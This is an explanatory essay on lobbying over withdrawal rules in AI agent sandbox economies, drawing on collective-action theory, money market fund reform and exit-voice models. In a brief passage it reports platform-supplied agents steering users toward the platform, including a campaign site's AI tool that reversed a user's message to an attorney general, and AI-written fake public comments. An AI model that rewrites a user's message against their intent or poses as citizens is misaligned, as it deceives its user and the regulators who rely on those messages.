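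That second figure is too favourable to the losers. It assumes that a company and a private individual have the same cost curve, and that everyone can contribute a tiny amount at almost no cost. Esteban and Ray thought that rising costs fit time better than money, since a volunteer runs out of hours but a rich lobby can give more money. They noted that rich lobbies "tend to be narrow and small". The calculation also assumes that all 5.1 million losers know about the rule. If only one in a hundred does, their chance of winning falls from 59% to about 12%.

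Some evidence supports the critics. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people could provide a shared benefit much as small groups did. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas, found that medium-sized villages were better at guarding their forests than small or large ones. But the people in both studies knew what was at stake and did not face a well-funded opponent.

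Large numbers of people have also responded to government proposals. In 2018 an EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million replies, according to an opinion piece in The Critic. Bloomberg Government's *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* reports that a 2025 US plan to drop the legal finding that greenhouse gases endanger health drew more than 300,000 comments from advocates, businesses, local leaders and others. A comment takes a few minutes, so this is the kind of small, widely shared effort at which Esteban and Ray expect large groups to do well.

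Such responses are unusual, though. Marcum and Paine (2026) write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a proposed US federal rule rarely receives 100,000 comments, and that the law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments but not how many there are. Clock changes affect everyone's daily life and climate policy is constantly in the news, but few people would hear about a change to a withdrawal cap.

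### Rivals with a common interest

The five deployers might also be competitors. Olson contrasted companies in a market, which want their rivals to leave, with lobbying groups, which nearly always welcome new members. The difference is whether one member's benefit reduces another's. If the operator halves the exit fee for everyone, a deployer loses nothing when a rival also pays less. If the operator lets the whole sandbox withdraw $50 million a month, every dollar one deployer takes out leaves less for the others. Large deployers should therefore find it easier to campaign together against a fee than to agree on how to share a quota.

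Competition gives each deployer a reason to lobby alone. A deployer that wins an exemption for itself alone gains an advantage over its rivals, and they can't free-ride on its spending. Deployers may therefore ask privately for special treatment instead of campaigning together. But competitors do join forces when they share an opponent, as app developers did against the app stores.

### Could AI agents organise everyone else?

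Olson wrote when organising people meant letters, meetings and paid staff. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of this work. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, people who cause harm and people who suffer it could often agree on a payment that left both better off. In Krier's example, a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' agents "solve the collective action problem instantly" by forming a coalition and naming a single price for accepting the pollution.

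Krier describes how such a coalition could set its price. In his example of homeowners facing a developer, each person privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who asks for too much risks ending the deal, and would not receive a larger share if it went through. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British government research agency ARIA, similarly describes agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on people's behalf.

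In the sandbox example, the outcome would depend on who starts with the right to decide. If the small participants and outsiders could veto the looser rule, the deployers would have to compensate them. The deployers gain $30 million and the others lose $60 million, so there would be no deal and the rule would stay. If the operator can change the rule without asking anyone, the losers have to pay to stop it. They would still gain as a group by paying, but each would again prefer the others to pay. Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who holds which rights at the start, and leaves that to courts and democratic politics.

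An agent that faithfully serves a self-interested owner has the same reason to free-ride as its owner. Agents could make conditional pledges easier. For example, 800,000 outsiders could each promise $5, payable only if enough others signed to raise $4 million, so nobody would waste money on a campaign too small to work. But someone who expected the pledge to succeed anyway would still do better by not signing.

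Agents might help more by spreading information. A personal agent could read every proposed rule change and warn its owner about a $10 loss the owner would otherwise miss. In Esteban and Ray's model, telling all the losers instead of 1% of them raises their chance of winning from 12% to 59%. This seems more realistic than instant bargaining, but it requires people who do not use a market to have agents that monitor it.

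The quality of those agents matters too. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. The paper is about markets, but several of the problems it raises also apply to lobbying. If an agent performs better with more computing power, people will spend more on it when more is at stake. A deployer with $6 million to gain would then buy better representation than a participant with $100 to lose. Shahidi and colleagues expect diminishing returns to extra computing, which would limit this advantage. Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power.

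They also distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies and which may steer users towards the platform's interests. Small participants who rely on an agent supplied by the operator might hear about a rule change only as the operator describes it. *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* (Antell, 2026) describes an extreme case from a campaign website. Antell typed a message thanking California's attorney general for trying to block a media merger, and the site's AI tool turned it into a request that he drop his opposition.

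### Who has used the cheaper tools

The best-documented campaign took place around Los Angeles, where the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted seven to five in June 2025 to reject proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The costs and benefits resembled those in the five-deployer example. The fees would have fallen on manufacturers, distributors and installers, while the health benefits would have been spread over millions of residents. The district's own analysis predicted that those benefits would total $25.43 billion over the coming decades, according to Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*.

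More than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered tools for advocacy. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

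The evidence does not show that the comments decided the vote. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the plan, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. It is unclear how much of the text AI wrote. But even with AI tools, the campaign needed money and a professional organiser to contact more than half a million people from CiviClick's database.

A similar campaign near San Francisco had an identifiable sponsor. A coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used the AI-integrated platform Speak4 to email members of the regional air board, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An astroturf campaign is a paid campaign that poses as a grassroots one.

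Astroturfing is older than generative AI. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how US telecoms companies hired public relations firms that flooded a regulator with comments in the names of fake and dead people during the fight over net neutrality. AI makes such comments cheaper to write and easier to vary, so a regulator is less likely to spot a form letter.

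Ordinary people use AI too. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes the rise to people who filed with the help of AI. This is encouraging evidence that AI makes it easier to speak up. However, a customer who complains to the bureau usually wants a company to fix their own problem. Complaining about a withdrawal rule would mostly benefit other people, so making complaints easier to write does less to overcome the free-rider problem there.

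Some institutions have learned to filter out fake responses. British officials judged that 76% of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping were fraudulent, according to a University of Edinburgh study described in Black (2026), *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*. Almost all the bots' answers opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported the plans. No sponsor is known. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reported nearly 28,000 responses, about the number left after removing the fraudulent ones.

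Even the number of comments can mislead. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that anyone could inflate the total shown on the US government's comment website. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true figure was just over 164,000, still a very high number. The government removed the question that allowed this from the comment form in September 2026.

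An operator that received 100,000 messages about a withdrawal cap would have to decide which to believe. It would already know the names, balances and fees of its five largest deployers. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to floods of messages that are easy to send by checking identities or charging for each post. Identity checks would help the operator count genuine small participants. A charge of $1 per message would deter bots, but it would also deter many people with $100 at stake, while a deployer with $6 million at stake would hardly notice it.

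## Which withdrawal rules would large deployers want, and what have such lobbies won in finance?

The five deployers in the earlier example all gained when the operator loosened the withdrawal rule for everyone, because the example assumed that each mainly wanted to take money out. That assumption fits some real lobbies, such as the American multinationals that campaigned for a tax holiday on profits held offshore. But a deployer could gain more from a private exemption, and one still putting money in may prefer a tight rule.

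### What an exemption is worth

Suppose an operator promises to pay $1 for each credit but limits how many credits participants can redeem each month. The queue is long, so participants who need dollars sooner sell their credits to others inside the sandbox for $0.80. If the operator then exempts one deployer from the limit, that deployer can buy a credit for $0.80 and redeem it for $1, a return of 25%. Economists call this income a rent because it comes from a favourable rule and not from producing anything. If the operator lifted the limit for everyone, nobody would sell a credit for much less than $1, and the $0.20 rent would disappear.

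A looser rule for everyone also divides large deployers among themselves. Over the coming year, a deployer takes W credits out of the sandbox. It also buys B credits with outside money, to pay for work by other people's agents. If the price of a credit rises from p to $1, the deployer gains

(1 − p)·(W − B)

The result is positive for a deployer that mostly cashes out and negative for one that mostly invests. The table compares a deployer that will take out 50 million credits and buy none with one that will take out 5 million and buy 40 million. A deployer without an exemption sells its credits inside the economy at the going price. One with an exemption redeems its own credits for $1 each and also buys 30 million from other participants to redeem.

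| Rule | Price of a credit inside | Gain or loss if cashing out | Gain or loss if still investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser for everyone | $1.00 | +$10 million | −$7 million |
| Same limit, exemption for this deployer | $0.80 | +$16 million | +$7 million |
| Tighter for everyone | $0.70 | −$5 million | +$3.5 million |
| Tighter for others, exemption for this deployer | $0.70 | +$19 million | +$14 million |

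Both deployers would do best if the operator exempted them and tightened the withdrawal limit on everyone else. Blocking withdrawals would also help them because rivals could spend their credits only inside the sandbox, perhaps on the exempt deployer's services, and could not use the money to compete with it elsewhere.

The table assumes that agents charge the same number of credits whatever a credit is worth. If they raised their prices as credits lost value, the investing deployer would gain less from a tight rule. The deployer will want to cash out one day, so it may oppose a looser rule for several years and then campaign for one.

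An exemption is worth less when other deployers have one too, because their purchases push up the price of credits. Suppose that every 10 million credits bought for redemption raise the price by one cent. A single exempt deployer that buys Q million credits earns Q·(0.20 − 0.001·Q) million dollars. It earns the most, $10 million, by buying 100 million credits, which raises the price to $0.90. If five exempt deployers compete, each buys about 33 million credits, the price reaches almost $0.97, and each earns about $1.1 million, a ninth of what the single deployer earns.

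An exempt deployer therefore has a reason to defend the general limit and oppose exemptions for others. An operator could break up a campaign for looser rules by exempting the company that leads it.

The exempt buyer's rent comes from the participants who sell to it at a discount. They do worse than they would if the rule were loosened for everyone, but slightly better than if no buyer were exempt, because the exempt buyer's purchases raise the price they receive. This changes if exempt withdrawals count towards the sandbox's overall limit, because the queue then gets longer for everyone else and the discount may grow.

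### When the operator should loosen the rule

A looser rule can be the right policy no matter who asks for it. The operator should loosen a limit if the trade and investment it prevents are worth more than the crisis losses it spares participants and people outside. The size of the discount on credits does not measure the limit's overall cost, because the buyer of a discounted credit gains what the seller loses. An operator might find that a milder rule protects people just as well, or that the limit itself frightens them into leaving.

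The effect of loosening a withdrawal rule or granting an exemption depends on the operator's reserves. If an operator has $80 million to back 100 million credits and pays $1 each for the first 50 million, it has only $30 million left for the other 50 million, or $0.60 each. A looser rule would then make deployers rush to withdraw, and an exemption would let one deployer withdraw before the rest. If the operator has $100 million, it can pay $1 for every credit, so nobody needs to rush.

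### Malaysia's closed gate

Malaysia imposed economy-wide controls on taking money out in September 1998, 14 months into the Asian financial crisis. That was too late to stop much of the money from leaving, according to a paper published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, Kaplan and Rodrik (2002) describe the main controls. Foreigners could not take their investments out for a year, and anyone who held assets abroad in ringgit, the national currency, had to bring them back. The government let profits and dividends from direct investment, such as factories, leave freely because the economy depended on that investment.

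Johnson and Mitton (2002), in *Cronyism and capital controls*, studied which companies gained from Malaysia's capital controls. They used a book that two researchers had finished before the crisis to identify which of 424 Malaysian companies had officers or major shareholders close to leading politicians. Some companies had ties to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and others to his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim. Most of these ties came from chance, such as school friendships, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Mahathir fired Anwar on 2 September, the day after the government announced the controls. If political favour is worth more under capital controls, companies close to Mahathir should have gained and companies close to Anwar should not.

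Share prices fitted that prediction. After allowing for size, debt and industry, Johnson and Mitton found that shares in companies connected to Mahathir returned about 20 percentage points more that month than shares in unconnected companies. Shares in companies connected to Anwar returned about 6 points less. The increased value of political connections accounted for about 32% of the estimated $5 billion that Mahathir's group gained. Connected companies had no such advantage in February 1998, when the market also rose strongly, so they did not simply do well in any recovery.

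Johnson and Mitton explain these gains by arguing that a government can support its friends more easily when money cannot leave the country. After the controls began, for example, the government took over and paid off some of the debts of Renong, a company with a well-connected chairman. The gains did not come from a discount like the one on credits, since Kaplan and Rodrik report no black-market premium for foreign currency. A sandbox operator that made loans or awarded contracts could likewise favour particular deployers even if credits traded at full value.

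The study shows who gained from Malaysia's capital controls, but not that any of them lobbied for the controls. The government also had a public reason to act, which was to stop traders in Singapore from betting against the ringgit. Kaplan and Rodrik found that Malaysia recovered faster after imposing the controls than South Korea and Thailand did after turning to the International Monetary Fund. When they compared the three countries over the same calendar months, the results were mixed and generally less favourable to Malaysia.

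Anwar fell from power just as the controls began, so nobody can use that month's share prices to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of Mahathir's victory. Only 14 companies depended mainly on Anwar, according to an earlier version of the study, Johnson and Mitton (2001). Political connections explained only about 3.4% of the variation in that month's returns.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the expected favours may not have arrived. *Malaysian Capital Controls* (Tamirisa, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) found from company accounts that connected companies outperformed others before the crisis but not after it. Either they received less support than investors had expected, or the benefits did not appear in their published accounts.

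Foreign investors did get some relief in February 1999. After months of talks with fund managers, the government replaced the one-year ban with an exit tax of up to 30% of the sum invested, the news bulletin SUNS (1999) reported. Lobbying may have helped, but the government also had its own reason for the change, because foreign funds seemed likely to leave all at once when the ban expired in September.

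### Why money market funds are a closer comparison

In the United States, fund companies and their customers have lobbied about the withdrawal rules for money market funds. These funds pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods. Investors can normally withdraw on any day, traditionally at exactly $1 a share, so households and companies use the funds much like bank accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, sets the rules.

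Large investors in these funds roughly resemble large deployers. The fund companies are more like operators, except that a public regulator oversees them. Both groups want easy withdrawals. Investors want access to their cash, and the companies need to promise it to sell the funds as a substitute for a bank account. Neither group has much use for a private exemption, because a share that anyone can redeem for $1 does not sell at a discount.

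The promise failed in September 2008, when Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt. The Reserve Primary Fund held just over 1% of its $62.5 billion in Lehman debt. Investors who left such a fund early received $1 a share although its assets were worth slightly less, so those who stayed bore the loss. According to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Chairman Calls Off Vote for Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), those who stayed were usually slower-moving individual investors. Within days, investors pulled more than $300 billion out of prime funds, which lend to companies and banks as well as to governments. The US Treasury had to guarantee the funds temporarily.

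A rule that lets everybody leave at any time gives an advantage to whoever leaves first. In a sandbox, the first to leave would probably be the large deployers whose agents watch the market continuously, even if the operator exempted nobody.

### The holdback that failed in 2012

In 2010 the SEC made the funds hold assets that were safer and easier to turn into cash quickly, and most of the industry cooperated. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, then wanted to remove investors' reason to run. According to PLANSPONSOR, her staff drafted two alternatives. A fund could let its share price move with the value of its assets, or it could keep the $1 price but accept both a capital buffer and a holdback. The buffer would be up to 1% of the fund's assets and would absorb losses. Under the holdback, investors could withdraw 97% of their money at any time but had to wait 30 days for the last 3%.

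An investor with $1 million could have taken out $970,000 at once and the other $30,000 a month later. If the fund lost more than its buffer during that month, the $30,000 would have absorbed losses before other investors' money did, so the investor could not have escaped the loss completely by leaving early.

The industry fought both alternatives. Paul Schott Stevens, president of the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade group, told a Senate committee in June that the changes under consideration "would destroy money market funds". In that testimony, *Perspectives on Money Market Mutual Fund Reforms* (Stevens, 2012), he insisted on keeping a stable share price and "ready liquidity". Large companies that used the funds also asked the SEC to keep the $1 share price and drop the buffer, as Schoeff and Goff (2012) reported in *Big business to SEC*.

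The ten biggest fund managers and the trade group spent $16.7 million on lobbying in 2010, $31.6 million in 2011 and $16 million in the first half of 2012, according to InvestmentNews' *Schapiro raises the white flag on money funds* (2012). These figures come from disclosures that mention money market funds but may cover other subjects too. One of the most outspoken critics was the head of Federated Investors, which earned 47% of its revenue from money market assets. He called the two alternatives a choice between death "by hanging or by bullet". But Federated spent only $230,000 of the $16 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Is Mary Schapiro losing the war on money funds?*. Federated tried to win over company treasurers and state officials, who could tell the SEC that the plan would hurt them too.

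The Treasury secretary, two presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks and the Systemic Risk Council (2012), a private group that campaigned for safer financial rules, supported Schapiro. But three of the SEC's five commissioners refused to back the proposal, and on 22 August she dropped it. In the *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), she complained that the public would not have a chance to comment on it.

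Some observers, including The New Economy in *Money market resistance causes havoc for mutual funds*, took this as an example of a concentrated interest lobbying at everyone else's expense. Fund companies certainly intended to stop the proposal and worked hard to do so. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would also have to show that the companies' campaign plausibly helped cause the result and that the result was against the public interest.

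Each of the three commissioners gave other reasons. Two Republicans, Daniel Gallagher and Troy Paredes, doubted that the plan would stop a run in a widespread crisis. They wanted the SEC to consider "gates", or temporary halts to withdrawals, as a separate option, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fight to Reform Money Market Funds Continues* (2012). Luis Aguilar, a Democrat and former lawyer for the fund manager Invesco, objected in his *Statement Regarding Money Market Funds* (2012) that nobody had studied how well the 2010 rules worked. He also feared that investors would move their money to less regulated products, as many large investors had warned they would.

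Aguilar's later conduct is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. Crane Data reported that he welcomed a study of the 2010 rules that SEC staff delivered in November 2012. In 2013 he called a new set of proposals "a step in the right direction", in the SEC's *Striving to Restructure Money Markets Funds to Address Potential Systemic Risk*. But those proposals did not include the holdback. The lobby may have influenced what he and his colleagues considered acceptable, but the public record is not enough to determine how much.

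In *Money Funds to Test Geithner Bernanke* (2012), a JPMorgan manager rejected the charge of too much influence, telling Treasury & Risk that the industry had spent "lots of time and money on proposed solutions". That may be true, but it does not answer the charge, because a lobby can offer useful ideas and also block a good rule.

### Fees, gates and the run of March 2020

In 2014 the SEC adopted a compromise that made prime and tax-exempt funds for institutions let their share prices move, but allowed funds for individuals and funds that invest in government debt to keep the $1 price. All 12 regional Federal Reserve presidents had pressed for an end to the $1 price, as Crane Data noted, and partly succeeded. The industry kept the $1 price for a large part of its business and avoided both the buffer and the holdback.

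The SEC also let the board of a non-government fund charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2%, or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Weekly liquid assets are those the fund can turn into cash within about a week. The SEC intended the suspension, called a gate, to give frightened investors time to calm down.

Fund companies had good access to the SEC before the vote. The SEC's file, *Comments on Proposed Rule*, lists calls and meetings between one commissioner's office and Goldman Sachs, Invesco and HSBC's fund business within a few days in July 2014. The office also held a call with Harvard Business School, some of whose professors favoured stricter rules in a later round. These records show who spoke with the office, but not whether the discussions had any effect.

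When the pandemic shook markets in March 2020, the threat of gates increased withdrawals from money market funds, according to analysis described in Morgan Lewis's *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023). Investors who saw a fund's liquid assets falling toward 30% had a strong reason to leave immediately, because they might be locked in if they waited. The threshold may also have discouraged managers from using their emergency cash, since spending it brought the fund closer to a gate. The Federal Reserve had to rescue the funds again.

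A withdrawal rule in a sandbox could fail in the same way. If an operator announced that it would halt withdrawals when its reserves fell to 30%, deployers' agents could track the reserves and withdraw at 31%. The fastest agents would get their funds out before the halt, and the rest would not.

### What the funds won and lost in 2023

The SEC asked for comments on possible reforms of money market funds in February 2021 and received 55 responses. Macartney, McCracken and Watson (2026), in *If it looks like a duck, and quacks like a duck…*, describe two camps. Fund companies opposed gates, fees tied to a threshold, and capital requirements like those for banks. The Systemic Risk Council, the campaign group Better Markets and some finance professors wanted stricter rules because the funds offered something like a bank deposit without bearing a bank's costs. The American Bankers Association,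 the banks' trade group, also urged the SEC to avoid far-reaching measures. Banks compete with money market funds for deposits, but some of the largest fund managers belong to banks.

In December 2021 the SEC proposed to remove the gates and introduce "swing pricing". The industry was pleased with the first change but not the second. Swing pricing lowers a fund's share price when many investors are leaving, so that those investors cover the cost of the sales needed to pay them. If the price swung from $1.00 to $0.995, an investor who withdrew $10 million would receive $50,000 less. The SEC proposed swing pricing only for institutional prime and tax-exempt funds.

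Fund companies argued that the idea did not fit their business. BlackRock, Fidelity and JPMorgan wrote that money market funds usually pay departing investors from cash and maturing loans, without selling assets. Several companies added that the SEC had no data showing that departing investors imposed costs on those who stayed.

The final rule of July 2023 passed by three votes to two, as Carroll, Cohen and Roberson (2023) report in *The SEC's Money Market Fund Reforms*. It changed four things that matter for withdrawals:

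- Funds can no longer close a temporary gate. They can still suspend withdrawals while they shut down for good, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) notes.
- The SEC dropped swing pricing.
- Prime and tax-exempt funds for institutions must charge a liquidity fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost is negligible. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms and Changes to Reporting Requirements* (2023) explains that the fee must reflect a good-faith estimate of what the withdrawals cost the fund.
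- Funds must hold at least 25% of their assets in a form they can turn into cash within a day, and at least 50% within a week.

Suppose investors withdraw a net $600 million, or 6% of assets, from a $10 billion fund in one day. If the fund estimates that the withdrawals cost it 0.3% of the amount withdrawn, a company that takes out $100 million pays a fee of $300,000. The company can still leave, but it cannot pass the cost to slower investors.

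The industry got the gates removed, and this was probably good policy as well. Capture isn't needed to explain the decision, because the SEC had evidence from March 2020 that gates could speed up a run, and it required larger reserves when it removed them.

Lobbying affected the decision on swing pricing, since the SEC wrote that commenters had persuaded it. But the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, believed that fees offered many of the same benefits with "fewer of the operational burdens", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC overhauls money-market fund rules to thwart rapid outflows*. That reason had nothing to do with the industry's profits. If he was right, the comments were informative lobbying, because they helped the SEC reach its own goal more easily.

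Macartney and colleagues are more suspicious of those comments. They point out that the companies advertised the funds to customers as being like cash, told banking regulators that the funds were nothing like banks, and then told the SEC that the funds were too much like cash for swing pricing. This inconsistency doesn't make the argument to the SEC wrong, but it gives a regulator good reason to check that argument against independent data.

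The mandatory fee was a defeat for the industry. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Out With the Old, in With the New* (2023), called it a "curveball" because the SEC had mentioned the idea only briefly among many alternatives. Hester Peirce, one of two commissioners who voted against the rule, supported removing the gates but thought the funds' boards could judge better than the SEC when to charge a fee (FindKnowDo, *SEC Finalizes Amendments to Money Market Fund Rules*).

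The campaigners for stricter rules lost more. They did not get capital requirements in 2014 or 2023, although public authorities had rescued the funds in 2008 and 2020. This is the best evidence of some capture in this case, because taxpayers still bear a risk that the funds do not pay for. But the SEC had its own argument, which was that capital buffers might suit banks better than investment products whose investors bear the losses.

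The 2023 rules still applied in August 2026, when Macartney and colleagues published their study. By then the industry had grown to $7.89 trillion, about three times its size when the holdback failed.

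## How does the option to leave affect a participant's influence over the rules?

When the SEC considered making money market investors wait for part of their cash, many large investors warned that they would move to less regulated products. They were arguing about a rule and threatening to leave because of it. The economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving or taking one's assets or business elsewhere, and voice means trying to change the rules from within by complaint, lobbying or voting.

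In a sandbox, the option to leave is hard to separate from influence over the rules, because the withdrawal rule largely determines how much it costs to leave. If a deployer successfully lobbies for a higher withdrawal cap, it can leave at a lower cost and can use that as a threat the next time it wants something.

### Railways, schools and the customers who left

In Nigeria, Hirschman saw the state railways keep losing freight to trucks while doing little to improve. Even peanuts bound for ports some 800 miles away went by road. He concluded that competition, which should have put pressure on the railways, had instead relieved it, because the customers who minded bad service most switched to trucks and stopped complaining. The lost revenue mattered little to managers who could count on public money. Without trucks, the same customers would have had to demand better service.

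Hirschman saw a similar pattern in American public schools. The parents who care most about a school's quality are likely to be its most effective critics, but they are often the first to choose a private school when standards slip. The economist Milton Friedman favoured vouchers, which would let parents express their views by moving their children. Hirschman objected that the direct way for parents to express their views was to state them.

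Hirschman believed that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit". A school, for example, has more reason to listen to parents it could lose. Easy exit makes people less likely to complain, but gives their complaints more weight when they do. He thought that loyalty, an attachment that makes members reluctant to leave, could keep them there long enough to speak up.

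The managers of a badly run monopoly may have "an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for their most troublesome critics, according to Hirschman, as quoted in Washington Monthly. In a sandbox, a selective exemption could serve the same purpose.

### When organising is worth the cost

Hirschman did not explain exactly when exit weakens voice and when it strengthens it. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, worked this out with game theory. In his model, the members of an organisation and its leaders share a benefit of size 1, which exists only while the members stay. The leaders' policy, x, is the share that goes to the members, and the leaders keep 1 − x. Three other quantities determine the result:

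- qC is what the members would get if they left.
- qL is what the leaders would get if the members left.
- w is what it costs the members to organise.

Gehlbach assumes that qC and qL add up to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the members stay. The surplus, 1 − qC − qL, is the amount that would be lost if they left.

The members decide whether to organise before the leaders set the policy. If they don't organise, the leaders make a single offer, and the members can only accept it or leave. The leaders have no reason to offer more than the members could get elsewhere, so the members receive

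x = qC

If the members organise, they negotiate. Gehlbach assumes that the two sides split the surplus equally, a standard result in bargaining theory called the Nash solution. The members receive their exit value plus half the surplus:

x = qC + (1 − qC − qL)/2 = (1 + qC − qL)/2

They organise if this is worth more than qC after they have paid w, which means that

w < (1 − qC − qL)/2

In a hypothetical case, an operator and a group of deployers together gain $100 million a year from the deployers' presence. The operator would make $30 million without them, and organising would cost the deployers $20 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the result changes with the value of leaving.

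| Value of leaving (qC) | Share if unorganised | Share if organised | Gain from organising | What the deployers do | Share they receive | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 | Organise | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 25 | Organise | 45 | 25 |
| 35 | 35 | 52.5 | 17.5 | Stay silent | 35 | 35 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | 5 | Stay silent | 60 | 60 |

When leaving becomes worth $1 more, organised deployers receive only 50 cents more, because the surplus shrinks and they get half of what remains. Unorganised deployers receive the whole dollar, because the operator has to match their exit value exactly. A better exit option therefore strengthens organised deployers but reduces the gain from organising. In economists' terms, exit and voice are complements for deployers who have already organised and substitutes for those still deciding whether to.

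Nobody leaves in this model, because the leaders know what it would take to keep the members and always offer at least that much. A good exit option can therefore help deployers even if they never use or mention it. In the last row, the deployers neither lobby nor leave, yet they receive more than in any other row. Gehlbach uses this distinction between voice and influence to reconcile Hirschman's fear that mobile people would speak up less with other scholars' observation that governments treat the owners of mobile capital especially well.

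The deployers' influence also depends on how well the operator would do without them. If it would make $50 million without them instead of $30 million, deployers with an exit value of $20 million would gain only $15 million by organising, which is too little to make it worthwhile. Gehlbach describes a similar pattern in Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with months of unpaid wages. The employers who paid late tended to dominate the local job market and had little to fear if workers quit.

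### Loyalty, and the operator's choice

The table also shows why loyalty may not benefit deployers. If they become reluctant to leave, and their exit value falls from $35 million to $20 million, they will organise and win $45 million instead of $35 million, but they will have only $25 million after paying for the campaign. Gehlbach calls this kind of loyalty an exit tax. Customer ratings that are worthless in any other market would act as an exit tax on a deployer. Another kind, a voice subsidy, makes people more willing to work for change. A trade association that already holds regular meetings would act more like a voice subsidy. If such a subsidy cut the cost of organising to $10 million, deployers with an exit value of $35 million would organise and keep $42.5 million.

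Leaders always benefit from making it harder for participants to organise, but restricting exit is risky because it may make them more likely to organise. Suppose an operator tightens its withdrawal rule and the deployers' exit value falls from $35 million to $20 million. The operator then keeps $80 million instead of $65 million if the deployers stay unorganised, and $55 million instead of $47.5 million if they organise. If the tighter rule raises the chance that they organise from 10% to 60%, the operator's average income rises from about $63 million to $65 million. If it raises the chance to 80%, average income falls to $60 million.

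An operator that tightened withdrawals purely to protect the outside economy would provoke the same reaction. A concession on withdrawals would also weaken the operator's position in later negotiations over trading fees or access to data. If organised deployers won a looser rule that raised their exit value from $20 million to $35 million, they would gain, by Gehlbach's formula, an extra $7.5 million each time they divided the same $100 million.

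### Whom can an operator afford to ignore?

The leaders in Gehlbach's model can offer members any share they like. In the game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017), a government has already taken something worth 1 from a citizen and can only keep it or give it back. The citizen chooses whether to leave, stay quiet or protest. If the government ignores a protest, the citizen can still leave or stay.

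| Outcome | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen protests and the government gives in | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen protests in vain, then leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen protests in vain, then stays | −c | 1 + L |

E is how much better off the citizen would be after leaving than after staying and accepting the loss, and it can be negative. L is the value to the government of keeping the citizen, and c is the burden of protesting. Staying quiet counts as "loyalty" in this game, even if the citizen feels no attachment and just has no better choice.

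Game theorists solve such a game from the last move. A citizen whose protest has failed will leave only if E is above 0. In that case the citizen has a credible exit threat, meaning one the citizen would carry out if the government refused. If E is 0 or less, the government can ignore the protest and keep both the benefit and the citizen. If the threat is credible, the government must choose between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the citizen, worth L. It gives in only if L is greater than 1, in which case Clark and his co-authors call it dependent on the citizen. A citizen who expects to win will protest if 1 − c is at least E, and will otherwise leave without protesting.

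Consider again the $1 billion sandbox in which five large deployers held $120 million each and 100,000 small participants held $4,000 each. Suppose its operator raises the exit fee from 5% to 10% of every balance, including money already inside. A deployer that leaves in protest still pays the higher fee, so the operator keeps what it took, as in the game. The table compares three deployers.

| | Large and mobile | Small and mobile | Large and trapped |
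|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fee (the 1 in the game) | $6 million | $200 | $6 million |
| Gain from leaving instead of staying | $1.5 million (E = 0.25) | $50 (E = 0.25) | −$9 million (E = −1.5) |
| Operator's loss of future income if it leaves | $18 million (L = 3) | $100 (L = 0.5) | $18 million (L = 3) |
| Cost of lobbying | $600,000 (c = 0.1) | $20 (c = 0.1) | $600,000 (c = 0.1) |
| Result | Lobbies and wins | Leaves without complaint | Stays and pays |

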